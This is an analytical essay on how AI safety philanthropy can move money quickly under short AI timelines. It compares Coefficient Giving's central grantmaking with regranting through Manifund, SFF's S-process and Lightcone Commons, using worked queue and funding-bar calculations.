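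If a careful review takes six months longer and projects lose value in proportion to the share of remaining time it uses up, a single careful reviewer still does better with two years left (0.19 versus 0.15) but worse with one year left (0.125 versus 0.15). Funders can avoid some of this trade-off, as Coefficient Giving has tried to do, by hurrying only the easy cases, where a longer investigation would rarely change the decision.

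In 2026 some people began to worry about "panic deployment", in which funders are so anxious to move large sums that they justify grants with only a vague sense that something should be done. When there is too much money for too few reviewers, funders can also favor polished proposals and projects that others already support. Copying other people's approvals is especially risky because one funder's mistake then attracts more money instead of criticism.

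In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) suspects that the field may be returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022, when the FTX Future Fund let many individuals award its money. He asks which grants from that time did the most harm. More public reviews of old grants would help answer this. Without them, nobody can say how much haste raises error rates, so the 70 and 40 percent figures above are guesses.

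### Do short timelines justify a lower bar?

The dispute over standards dates back to at least 2023, when a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy warned about the unilateralist's curse after a small organization started a program that sent applications to more than 50 funders. In the grantmaker's experience, a substantial fraction of rejected projects, though far from all, seemed likely to do more harm than good.

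Several people objected. One said that this argument had centralized decisions in a small group whose record didn't justify it. The program's founder argued that informed people in the field rarely agree that a project is harmful, so a funder would need to be very confident before keeping others from even considering it. She also pointed out that the donors were already giving money away, and that better options might lead them to fund fewer harmful projects.

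Others disagreed about how high the bar for funding should be. The head of one fund thought that existing funders already supported most of what was worth supporting, and that many of the projects they rejected were harmful or had little upside. One of that fund's own evaluators disagreed. He was confident that some grants just below the current bar were good, and said they would have been funded a year earlier. He reasoned that if the community had $10 billion and ten years, it could spend $1 billion a year, and he guessed that it was spending $100–200 million. Coefficient Giving alone now plans to give about $1 billion in a year, so the gap is much smaller than it was.

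The sharpest disagreement was about political campaigns. One commenter wanted funders to lower the bar and worry less about harm, because there might be only months left to win a moratorium on AI development. Another feared that vague or unachievable demands would create opposition and damage later, better campaigns. The first asked how much later those campaigns would come. Spoiling them loses nothing if they would come only after transformative AI. But people are still campaigning more than three years after that exchange, so in this case there were later campaigns to protect.

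A simple calculation separates the parts of this dispute. Suppose a project does *B* units of good if it succeeds and *D* units of damage if it fails, and the same money and staff time could do *c* units of good elsewhere. Funding it makes sense if its chance of success is greater than

*(c + D)/(B + D)*

Suppose *B* = 5 and *c* = 1. If failure only wastes money, *D* is 0 and the project needs a 20 percent chance of success. If funders have more money than they can use in the time left, *c* falls, and halving it lowers the required chance to 10 percent. But if failure does as much harm as success does good, the project needs a 60 percent chance, and halving *c* lowers this only to 55 percent. Plentiful money and a near deadline can therefore justify funding many more projects that are unlikely to succeed, but they barely change the standard for dangerous projects.

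A short horizon doesn't always lower *c*. Funders can save money for somewhat longer timelines, where it would probably do more to prevent a takeover, according to Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* Staff time is also scarce, so a central funder that spends it on marginal proposals may neglect better ones. A separate funder with its own reviewers could take on the marginal proposals without using the central funder's staff time.

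### Projects that can do harm

It would make sense to let any single funder approve a project if the worst it can do is waste money, and to seek wider agreement when a project could do lasting damage. Most small research grants, training courses and software tools probably risk only money, though very bad ones can hurt the field's reputation. Some political campaigns could do lasting damage, as could research that might speed up AI or help people misuse it.

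Funders may be tempted to support a risky project because someone else would fund it anyway, but if several funders excuse a harmful grant this way, they may together be the reason it happens. In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a donor whose policy is to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety used a similar defense, noting that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. The donor still accepted criticism of this policy as fair on the view that people should consider what would happen if everyone who reasons like them acted the same way, and said that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had policies correlated with the donor's own.

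Funders will also disagree about which projects are dangerous. If each of five funders raises a false alarm about 10 percent of harmless projects, 41 percent of those projects will face at least one objection. Treating every objection as a veto would block a lot of good work. A better rule would be for an objection to trigger a majority vote. If each funder approves 80 percent of good projects, the vote would approve 94 percent of them. If AI timelines are short, the vote would have to take days or weeks instead of months.

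## Is a large central funder faster in practice?

When fewer people make funding decisions, fewer have to agree, but each has more proposals to review. An understaffed funder can therefore be slow even if it decides quickly on each project it reviews. Coefficient Giving directs more AI safety money than anyone else, and it says it doesn't have enough staff to do so.

### Too few grantmakers

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving was trying to hire at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists for its teams on global catastrophic risks. It expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It warned that if it hired one person fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. It extended the deadline by a week because too few people had applied.

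A one-year delay loses more value the sooner transformative AI is expected. If its yearly chance of arriving is constant and set to fit Greenblatt's forecasts, $30 million that arrives a year late loses about 15 percent of its value, or $4.4 million. If the average time left is two years, it loses 39 percent, or about $12 million. Coefficient Giving was recruiting when it gave the $30 million figure, so it had a reason to make the effect of each vacancy sound large.

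A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving in early 2026, after two and a half years there, described the same shortage. He estimated, quickly and with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time. If they place $1 billion in a year, that is $17–33 million each. He regularly saw proposals that might have been good enough get rejected or delayed because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. About a third of his own time went to other work, such as advising grantees, hiring and writing strategy memos. He was encouraging people to join his profession, so he too had a reason to stress the need. But he also criticized his former employer, saying that it had probably hired too slowly and that such a mistake would matter less if it did less of the field's grantmaking.

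When Ajeya Cotra began making technical research grants in November 2022, she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who mainly funded technical safety projects. The technical team still had only three grant investigators in late 2025. That year, Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical safety giving, from $46 million to $157 million, and made more than 200 technical safety grants, which is more than one a week for each investigator.

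The backlog may have hidden fewer good projects than these numbers suggest. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back. But when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. If that is still true, new grantmakers will do more good by helping to create projects than by reading applications faster.

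### Why organizations wait for money that exists

The SFF evaluator who doubted that grantmaking needs rare expertise could also name five organizations that could each use another $10 million well, even by Coefficient Giving's standards. The evaluator asked why Coefficient Giving hadn't already filled these gaps if it had idle money.

Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, mostly within the past year, so the question was why they hadn't received more. Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups, but he mentioned the funding bar, the wait for staff to review or reassess grantees, and some organizations' efforts to find other funders so that they depend less on Coefficient Giving.

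Hiring more grantmakers would help organizations waiting for a review or reassessment, but it would do little for those below the funding bar and nothing for those that want a different funder. So the apparent delay comes partly from a staff shortage, partly from a deliberate choice about standards, and partly from one funder being so large. Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can tell how much each contributes.

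Coefficient Giving closed its public *Request for Proposals* for AI governance in January 2026 to free staff for active grantmaking. Even while the call was open, Coefficient Giving preferred that projects needing less than $200,000 a year find money elsewhere. Closing a call can also hide delay, because figures for decision times leave out projects that nobody reviews.

### How long decisions take

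Funders publish more promises about speed than measurements of it. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* is the best description of how the largest funder makes grants. It replaced a document of the same title from when the organization was called Open Philanthropy. Some programs have had their own targets, including the 2025 technical program in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* and Open Philanthropy's field-building grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues measured response times at the LTFF, a smaller funder.

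| Funder and stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, typical investigation | 1–3 months | Its description |
| Coefficient Giving, complex or multi-year investigation | 4–6 months | Its description |
| Coefficient Giving, internal approval | Often 1–2 weeks | Its description |
| Coefficient Giving, formal approval to payment | 22 days for US nonprofits and individuals, 76 for foreign universities | Measured medians, 2024 |
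| Open Philanthropy, technical research, application to decision | About 2 months | Target |
| Open Philanthropy, field-building, application to decision | 8 weeks in most cases | Target |
| Astralis Foundation, application to decision | 8 weeks at most | Target |
| Bergal and colleagues, LTFF response | 29 days | Measured median, January 2022 to April 2023 |

Together, these stages mean that a US nonprofit would typically wait two to four months between the start of an investigation and payment, or five to seven months for a complex project. For the AI governance call, Coefficient Giving also allowed itself up to six weeks to screen applications before that. The claim that a large funder takes three to six months may therefore be right for many applicants. But Coefficient Giving has published measurements only for the last stage, so these totals are estimates.

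Some of these times have probably fallen. Open Philanthropy used to allow six to nine months or more for its largest or most complicated investigations, though it could handle a small or urgent grant in a week or less. A typical investigation now takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, up from 2–10 hours, so applicants seem to be doing more of the work.

The LTFF's median of 29 days looks much better, but it measures the time to a response, not to payment, and the fund's grants averaged only about $37,000. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest half took, and at least one critic complained that the fund was missing its own eight-week standard. Small grants can also be slow. One applicant to SFF waited about five months for a decision that brought in $90,000, in a year when SFF was changing its process. The targets at Open Philanthropy and Astralis are nearly identical, so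 they aren't evidence that either kind of funder is faster.

Brewer, an insider, wrote in *A personal take on why (and why not) to work on AI* that Open Philanthropy was fast for a foundation of its size but slow compared with startups and almost all other AI safety organizations. Her admission is more credible because she was encouraging people to apply for jobs there. Asked about the slowness, she explained that grants needed approval from senior people who had very little time. Junior grantmakers therefore spent longer on each investigation so that the senior people could decide without asking further questions. Having few deciders was thus one cause of the delay. Brewer was writing before the 2026 changes, which reduced the number of approvals for a typical grant.

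Coefficient Giving decided on the Resolution grant within six weeks, so it can move fast when a project is a priority. But if staff drop other work to do this, other applicants wait longer.

### Why a busy team is slow

A simple model of a queue explains how a team can work quickly and still keep people waiting for months. Suppose a team can handle *μ* cases a month on average and *λ* new ones arrive. Arrivals are random, some cases take longer than others, and the team takes them one at a time in order. If review times follow the standard exponential distribution, the average time from arrival to decision, in months, is

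*W = 1/(μ − λ)*

A team that can handle 10 cases a month needs about three days for each. If 9 arrive a month, the average case takes one month, including 27 days of waiting. If 9.8 arrive, it takes five months. The staff work at the same pace in both situations, but in the second they have almost no spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

These are long-run averages, and at 9.8 cases a month the queue would take decades to reach its full length. After two years, a team that started with no backlog would still take a little over a month and a half to decide a case. Over a short horizon, the existing backlog therefore matters most. If 50 cases are already waiting, the next applicant waits five months, however many arrive later.

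A small increase in capacity can greatly shorten decision times. If the overloaded team could handle 11 cases a month instead of 10, its average decision time would fall from five months to 25 days. A funder could get a similar result by discouraging applications. Cutting them from 9.8 to 9 a month would reduce the average to one month, but only by turning away about one applicant in twelve. This is one reason to be careful with a funder's average decision time, which can improve when the funder closes a call.

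### One queue or two

The same model provides a good argument for centralization. Take two separate teams that can each handle 10 cases a month and each receive 9. The average case takes one month at either of them. If the two teams share a single line, and whoever is free takes the next case, the average falls to 0.53 months. With *ρ* as the share of capacity in use, here 0.9, the formula is

*W = 1/[μ(1 − ρ²)]*

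The shared line is faster because neither team is ever idle while an applicant waits for the other. The time saved also matters more when timelines are short. When the teams work at 90 percent of capacity, sharing saves about two weeks, which is 2 percent of a two-year horizon and 0.4 percent of a ten-year one. At 98 percent, it saves two and a half months, or 10 percent of two years.

This result depends on staff being interchangeable, their number being fixed, and all cases being alike. In practice, grantmakers specialize, so an expert on protecting AI models from theft can't easily take over the review of a political campaign. Coefficient Giving has separate teams for technical research, governance, field-building and short timelines, so its applications probably already wait in several lines.

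Real cases also differ greatly in size. Say one team gets 90 small cases a month and could handle 100, while another gets 9 large ones and could handle 10. Including the wait, small cases take about three days and large ones about a month. If both teams took cases from one line in order of arrival, large cases would take about ten days, but small ones would take about a week because some would wait behind large ones. The average time across all cases would rise. A central funder can avoid this with a fast lane for small cases. Coefficient Giving has something like this, since certain senior staff can recommend grants from a small pool without the standard approval.

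Separate funders can get most of the benefit of a shared line if applicants go to whichever funder is less busy. But founders rarely know which one that is, so they apply to all of them. If all 18 monthly applicants applied to both teams, and each team investigated every applicant, each would get 18 cases a month but could handle only 10, so both lines would keep growing. A founder who applies to several funders at once may get a faster answer while slowing down everyone else, unless the funders divide up the investigations or stop when another funder says yes.

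The assumption of a fixed staff matters most for the choice between one funder and several. If a central funder can hire everyone a second funder could hire, it will usually be faster. But if the second funder brings in people who would never have worked for the first, it adds capacity. One critic of Coefficient Giving's technical strategy sent the organization the names of about ten people whose judgment he trusted. Many of them didn't want to give up research for a grantmaking job but would have liked a budget to award on the side.

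### Can a large funder grow in time?

More money is probably coming, partly from shares in AI companies. Stan reported that Berger compared the expected new giving, across all causes, to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. If timelines are short, that money would help little unless someone could award it in time.

A prominent advocate of having more funders doubts that any large grantmaking organization can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together gave about $1.4 billion across all their causes in 2025, so his limit would imply at most $2.8 billion in 2026. He notes that the Gates Foundation took roughly 25 years to reach its current level of giving. He runs a firm that advises major donors and manages a small global health fund, so he would benefit if donors spread their money more widely. He discloses this and asks readers to discount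 his arguments accordingly.

His ceiling is only a rule of thumb, but it shows that a funder could grow enough to overcome the shortage in ten years but not in two. If Coefficient Giving awards $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 and doubles that amount every year, it will award a total of $6 billion in 2027 and 2028. That would be a small part of the tens of billions that Muehlhauser says donors hope to give. The total for 2027 through 2030 would be $30 billion.

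For AI safety, though, Coefficient Giving has already grown faster than this. It is on track to nearly triple its giving in 2026, largely by making bigger grants. Staff time seems to limit the number of decisions more than the number of dollars. The funder can give more without making many more decisions by making large grants to organizations its staff already know, but someone still needs to investigate small and unfamiliar projects.

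Global health funding also shows that a large funder can commit money faster than it can make grants. Otis Reid, who leads that work at Coefficient Giving, reported in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) that Coefficient Giving had committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommended grants for the year but had funded only $373 million by the end of November. Of the $3.5 billion in new commitments, $2 billion is for malaria. Coefficient Giving will give that $2 billion to GiveWell, which will make the grants, so one of Coefficient Giving's biggest increases will rely on another organization's decisions.

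Hiring can add capacity within a couple of years, at least from a low base. The technical safety team roughly tripled its staff in a year and also tripled its grants, and one member thought the grants were about as good per dollar as before. In March, Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people during 2026, across all its work. Its *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* advertised jobs on a new team whose grantmakers would each allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. But new staff need managers, and Muehlhauser said a lack of experienced ones limited how many young people he could hire.

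AI may also ease the staff shortage. Coefficient Giving has begun using it for grant write-ups and cost-effectiveness estimates, partly to reduce the number of staff it needs. If AI advances as fast as people with short timelines expect, these tools should improve quickly. But applicants will have them too, and may submit many more proposals.

### What several large funders would cost

The advocate proposes building several large peers of Coefficient Giving without shrinking it. He would rather have two organizations of its present size than one twice as big. Donors could start new foundations or expand funds that already award tens of millions of dollars a year. He thinks one organization rarely suits both $100,000 seed grants and $100 million grants, because they need different speeds and different amounts of checking. Specialized funders could support a project at each stage of its growth.

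He accepts that this would have drawbacks, starting with competition for senior grantmakers, who are already hard to find. One member of Coefficient Giving's technical team learned, when he got his offer, that he was the only candidate left. Coefficient Giving also competes with AI companies, where some of the people it wants could earn millions of dollars a year. A new foundation might just hire grantmakers away from existing ones, leaving the field with more organizations but no more grantmaking capacity.

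Whether that is worthwhile depends on whom the new funder hires next. Imagine that two grantmakers leave a central funder and spend six months setting up a new one. The field loses one grantmaker-year of work. If two years remained at the start, one recruit from outside the field could then work for 18 months and more than make up the loss. If only one year remained, the new funder would need two such recruits just to make up the loss. If every recruit comes from another AI safety funder, the field never makes it up.

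New funders would probably also make worse grants at first. If a funder's grants are 20 percent less valuable in its first year and normal afterwards, it loses 10 percent of its total value over two years but only 2 percent over ten. A short horizon therefore favors experienced funders. But making a somewhat worse grant now is better than leaving the money in an account for a year, which would lose half its value if exactly two years remained.

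Separate organizations would also duplicate work. Each needs its own lawyers, payment systems and investigations, and two funders sometimes make large grants to the same grantee without realizing it. Sharing plans would prevent much of this, but it would take more staff time.

### The largest funder's case for more funders

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving called for more funders in the field. It said it could typically find outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main funder.

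Although Good Ventures is the largest funder, it won't or can't take some of the best opportunities. It declines certain projects, and conservative policy groups may not suit it. Policy groups also benefit from donors who match their politics or region. And many of the best grantees want most of their money to come from elsewhere, so Coefficient Giving may be unable to give them more until another donor does. In such cases, a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more.

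This matching effect may account for much of the claimed advantage. If a marginal Good Ventures dollar does one unit of good and a dollar at the better grantee does *v* units, an outside dollar does *v* units itself and adds *v − 1* by moving a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth *v*. The total gain is *2v − 1*, so an outside dollar is twice as valuable as a marginal Good Ventures dollar when *v* is 1.5, and five times as valuable when *v* is 3.

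Coefficient Giving did not publish the calculation behind its range, and the range predates its expansion in 2026. The organization also has an interest in attracting donors. In 2025 it was advising more than 20 donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and its partnerships team grew from 2 people to 10. A donor who follows its advice adds money without adding much independent judgment. However, it also pointed donors to two rivals, Longview and AISTOF, and said that others could correct its blind spots.

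Coefficient Giving gave its own slowness on technical safety research as an example, and said it was glad that AISTOF had been funding some of this work independently before Coefficient Giving caught up. But AISTOF was still small. Estimates of its 2025 giving range from $10 million to $15 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety that year, so AISTOF could have replaced only a fraction of Coefficient Giving's grants.

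## How can many separate funders move money quickly?

An independent funder can approve a project without waiting for anyone else, but a small one may have little money and no staff to find projects. To address this, some AI safety donors give individuals a budget to award on their own. Others share applications and evaluators, while each donor keeps control of their own money.

### Regranting

In regranting, a donor or fund gives individuals budgets to award as grants at their own discretion. Manifund has run such a program for AI safety every year since 2023. The experts it picks, called regrantors, have had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000, according to *Reviewing AI safety regranting* by Richardson, who works at Manifund. A regrantor who likes a project commits the money publicly, often with a short explanation, and Manifund handles approval and payment. Because no committee has to agree,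 Manifund can confirm some grants within days.

Manifund reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in its 2025 program. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, averaging about $14,000. Several grants of $500 to $1,000 helped people travel to conferences. The largest was $200,000 from the researcher Neel Nanda to Forethought, which he had asked to apply.

More than half of the money went to eight projects. Seven of those received money from at least two regrantors, and Forethought received money from five. The regrantors may have noticed the same good projects independently, but they may also have followed one another, since they can read each other's public comments.

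Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 in grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Someone new can start with the few excellent projects they know about, while a professional with tens of millions to give has already funded the obvious ones. It is also easier to give someone a budget, and increase it if their grants turn out well, than to hire and manage them. Manifund hopes to raise $5 million for 2026. That would cover 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 more with $50,000 each, leaving about $1 million for top-ups and Manifund's 5 percent share.

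Regrantors can decide quickly because they often know the applicants, but this also creates conflicts of interest. In the discussion he started about the FTX Future Fund, Young reports secondhand stories that friend groups performed for regrantors and that one regrantor gave money to people they found attractive. The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private, while Manifund publishes names and grants, so outsiders can at least look for favoritism. Manifund's Austin Chen replied to Young that the worst mistakes of that period were probably failures to make good grants.

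Many of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at AI companies. They know the technical work well, but a group that wants to investigate those companies may need other funders.

### The Timaeus grants

Manifund's most prominent success is Timaeus, a research group that later became part of Resolution. In 2023 four regrantors gave Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues $143,200 to study how structure develops inside a neural network during training and whether this could help with alignment. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland and knew more about him than an application would show.

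Hoogland told Richardson that this was the team's first research funding and let it start months earlier. He also thought public backing from well-known researchers helped it raise money later. Timaeus went on to receive $500,000 from SFF and $1.56 million from Open Philanthropy.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* compares the early donors to startup investors. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's $160 million grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what it raised in 2023. On this basis, the original regrants are now "worth" $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting program has had available to spend.

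The 20 percent is a guess. Manifund considers it conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but admits the right share is unclear. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption | Return | Value of the regrants |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus gets credit for 20% of $160M, as Manifund assumes | 53-fold | $7.6M |
| Credit for 50% | 133-fold | $19.1M |
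| Credit for 5% | 13-fold | $1.9M |
| Credit for 20% of the $108M base grant only | 36-fold | $5.2M |
| Credit for 20% of $160M, with dilution | 27-fold | $3.9M |

The last row adjusts for dilution, which Manifund leaves out. When a startup sells new shares, its early investors own a smaller part of it. If donors in each of the three years after 2023 had bought 20 percent of Timaeus, the first donors would have kept about half of their original stake.

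A more basic problem is that Manifund measures return by later funding instead of results, so the return would be just as high if Resolution's research failed. If the regrantors' public support helped persuade later funders, as Hoogland believes, those funders' money is weaker evidence that the project was good.

The figure also can't show that regranting works better than other ways of giving. Other donors provided the remaining $456,500 that Timaeus raised in 2023, and Manifund's method gives them the same 53-fold return.

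Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway. If there was a 20 percent chance that Timaeus would never have started without the regrants, they would account for about $1.5 million of the $7.6 million, plus whatever the team gained by starting months earlier. That is more than ten times what the regrants cost, so they look like very good grants even on a skeptical reading, provided Resolution turns out to be worth its money.

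But Manifund picked this example with hindsight, out of 331 grants to 201 projects, for a post that asks for donations. Some of the other successes in the post are also impressive. In October 2023, for example, a regrantor spent $7,200 so that Rob Long, who studies AI consciousness, could do five weeks of research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Apollo Research, another success, had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF when regrantors added $335,000, so it is weaker evidence that regrantors find projects early. A fair test would compare all of one year's regrants with all of another funder's grants from the same year.

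### How the S-process divides money

Regrantors each decide alone, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) combines several people's judgments using the S-process, short for "simulation process." SFF (2023) explains that each evaluator, or "recommender," states how much good more money would do at each project. Software then has the recommenders take turns, each giving the next bit of money to the project where they think it would do the most good. The funders decide how much to entrust to each recommender.

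Suppose Fiona has $400,000 to give and George has $200,000. Two evaluators, Ann and Ben, have studied a research lab, a training course and a newsletter. Fiona entrusts $300,000 to Ann and $100,000 to Ben, and George entrusts all $200,000 to Ben, so Ann and Ben direct $300,000 each. Each evaluator scores how much good the first, second and third $100,000 would do at each project.

| Project | Ann's scores | Ben's scores |
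|---|---|---|
| Lab | 10, 8, 5 | 6, 4, 2 |
| Course | 7, 4, 1 | 9, 7, 3 |
| Newsletter | 3, 1, 0 | 5, 2, 1 |

Ann goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab. Ben gives $100,000 to the course. Both make the same choice on their second turn, because the lab's second $100,000 is still Ann's best option (8) and the course's is still Ben's (7). On her last turn, Ann picks the lab again (5). Ben values the newsletter's first $100,000 (5) above the course's third (3), so he picks the newsletter.

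The lab ends up with $300,000, the course with $200,000 and the newsletter with $100,000. Fiona pays for all of the lab's grant and a third of the other two, and George pays the rest.

If Ann and Ben had planned separately, Ann would have given $200,000 to the lab and $100,000 to the course, while Ben would have given $200,000 to the course and $100,000 to the lab. The course would have received $300,000 and the newsletter nothing. Both think the newsletter's first $100,000 does more good than the course's third, so they both prefer the result of the shared process. Neither needed the other's consent for any choice.

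The real process uses curves instead of three round numbers, and it covers far more projects. It also depends on honest scores, since an evaluator could hide their enthusiasm for a popular project and hope someone else pays for it. thezvi (2026), who has been an SFF recommender four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system to some extent, but not without it being obvious.

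### Paying before the round ends

The S-process is slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a round takes six to eight months. The deadline for its main 2026 round was April 22, and it planned to pay grantees by the end of the year, so some may wait eight months, which is a third of the time left if only two years remain.

SFF gives certain people, called speculators, budgets for speculation grants, which they can award alone without waiting for a funding round. Most organizations receive the money within a month of approval. If the later round also backs the project, the first part of its recommendation repays the speculator's budget. Suppose a speculator gives a project $30,000 in May and the round recommends $100,000 in September. The project gets another $70,000, and $30,000 returns to the speculator's budget. If the round recommends nothing, the project keeps its $30,000 and the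 speculator's budget is not repaid.

Good predictions therefore let a speculator make more grants with the same budget. Suppose a speculator starts with $100,000, spends everything before each round and gets 70 percent of it back. With three eight-month rounds in two years, they can make grants worth $219,000. With a round every three months, they can make grants worth $314,000. Frequent rounds help speculators as well as the projects that wait for the full process.

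This rule also rewards speculators for guessing what the recommenders will like. An unusual project might be a better use of the money, but the speculator is less likely to be repaid for funding it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that speculation grants exceeded the final recommendations by only $0.59 million, in a round that recommended $34.33 million. That could mean speculators took few risks, or that they judged projects well.

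Speculators also largely control which projects SFF's rounds consider. A project needs a speculation grant to be sure of consideration, and more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add other projects, but rarely do. Approval from one speculator is enough, so access is fairly open, and recommenders don't have to read every application.

### Strain in SFF's 2026 round

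Even after this filter, SFF's main 2026 round had more than 200 applications. SFF expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours, so twelve recommenders would spend about 360 hours in total. They would have less than two hours per application and would direct about $175,000 per hour of work.

thezvi consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as much, and still felt short of time despite already knowing many of the applicants. He described the process as under "a lot of strain." SFF asked recommenders to interact with every application several times, and he thought that nobody could keep so many in mind at once. Better software, including AI tools, helped during the round. He still thought well of the process overall, and would have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more money than the round had.

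In *SFF is very suboptimal*, another of that year's recommenders was more critical, calling the process slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders. The recommender still thought the grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same money. The head of the organization that runs SFF published a reply.

That estimate is one person's impression, but it suggests that the choice of grants may matter more than the delay. If SFF achieves 70 percent of what is possible, weak choices lose 30 percent. With the constant yearly rate of 0.16 that fits Greenblatt's forecasts, the five-month wait from the deadline to the recommendations loses about 6 percent. The delay would matter more only if the horizon were very short; with exactly one year left, a five-month wait would lose 42 percent.

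Having many recommenders didn't save much time here because SFF asked all of them to look at every application. Twelve recommenders who each specialized in a few areas could have spent far longer on each one.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and helped develop SFF's software, launched Lightcone Commons in the summer of 2026. It uses a version of the S-process that any number of donors can join. Evaluators can review only the applications in areas they know. They spend at least 40–50 hours getting started and another 20–30 hours on each round.

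Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, Fiona has $400,000 and would give a project up to $100,000 if she were the only donor, while George has $200,000 and would give it up to $150,000. Fiona pays about $67,000 of the first $100,000 and George pays about $33,000. George then pays the last $50,000 alone. This is meant to keep donors from waiting for others to pay. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes how investors want to get into a good startup first, but donors would rather go last, because they can spend their money on something else if others pay for the project.

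Donors can see the applications and most of the evaluations before they commit money, and can leave before they lock in their final allocations. They then have two months to pay. Anyone who fails to pay can't take part again.

Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months, with recommendations two months after each deadline and payment within another month. A project that just makes the deadline should have its money within three months, while one that just misses it may wait six. If applications arrive evenly over time, the average wait is about four and a half months. That is much faster than an annual round but no faster than a typical Coefficient Giving grant.

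Donors can speed up grants by giving individuals budgets to award immediately, as with SFF's speculation grants. The budget is repaid if a later funding round agrees with the grant. Donors can review these grants themselves, ask for a short checklist, or let the money go out at once. Lightcone Commons limited these grants in its first round, but it eventually wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks.

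Evaluators on the platform can criticize a project in writing, but nobody can veto another donor's grant. This keeps disagreements from delaying grants, but it offers little protection against the unilateralist's curse if a donor ignores the criticism.

Donors pay 5 percent on top of their grants, with 3 percent going to the platform and 2 percent to the evaluators they follow. An evaluator who directs $5 million would earn $100,000, which may attract capable people who would not take a full-time grantmaking job. The fee also rewards evaluators for winning donors' trust, which they could do without choosing good grants, especially if nobody can tell for years which grants worked.

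Lightcone Commons closed its first round to applications in late August. At launch it had expected to distribute $15–25 million, and it later raised that estimate to $45 million. It aimed to announce recommendations around October 22, and the donors had settled on their grants by mid-November. The new platform went from launch to tens of millions of dollars in planned grants within a few months, though it started with existing software, experienced evaluators and two very rich donors.

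### Small funds built for speed

Some funders don't use grant rounds. Manifund recommends AISTOF and BlueDot's Rapid Grants to applicants who need a quick answer. Each has a small team that can approve grants on its own. AISTOF also helps pay for the Alignment Project, a £27 million research program run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The project received more than 800 applications in its first round and shortlisted 101 for a full application. Joining a program like this lets a small fund support work it doesn't have the staff to review, although a program this large can't decide as fast as AISTOF can alone.

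New funds can also start quickly if someone else handles the paperwork. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, asked Manifund for help with logistics, sent a plan for review and opened his program the same day. By July 2026 he had made ten grants of $10,000 each, mostly for technical safety work. He wanted to fund ideas that other funders might hesitate to support.

Before it closed, the LTFF showed that a small fund can handle many applications. It funded 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, about 20 a month, according to Bergal and colleagues. It accepted 37 percent of applications, so it probably handled more than 50 applications a month.

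### The case for "unhobbled" donors

In May 2026, advocates of more individual giving called for "unhobbled donors," meaning people who give early and directly, take risks and are willing to support political work under their own names. They argued that donations in 2026 could achieve things that donations in 2028 could not, because politicians were still forming their views on AI, new organizations needed years to earn trust, and the large amount of money coming from AI companies would arrive slowly.

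Part of this argument concerns what large funders can't do, however fast they become. METR cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation without compromising its independence as an evaluator. American tax law limits lobbying by groups that receive tax-deductible donations, so some political work needs donors who will give up the deduction. American law also caps what a person may give directly to a political campaign, at $7,000 according to the advocates. A thousand donors could give $7 million under that cap, but one billionaire could give only $7,000. Many donors are better than one for these purposes whether AI timelines are long or short, but short timelines make finding them more urgent.

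The advocates also want small donors to start projects that large funders can later expand. They suggest a large funder could pay a rebate to a project's earlier donors, who could then fund something else. This would work much like repaying a speculation grant, and would help with donors' preference to go last.

The argument offers no evidence for its claim that such donors can have orders of magnitude more impact than large grantmakers, and the published version expresses low confidence about the size of the effect. Some of its premises are also out of date. It described the large funders as unprepared to spend early, but Coefficient Giving sped up sharply that summer. Anthropic's public offering, which looked distant in May, has already happened, though employees may have to wait months to sell their shares.

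Its plan for recruiting donors also fits poorly with its urgency. The advocates expect that finding and persuading new donors will take months or years, and that most will need trusted advisers before they can make complicated grants. If two years are left, a donor who needs a year to prepare misses half that time. Existing donors would have a faster effect by giving sooner.

A busy donor who gives directly may just copy a friend's opinion, so direct giving may not preserve the individual views that the advocates say pooled funds average out.

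### Small sums and familiar names

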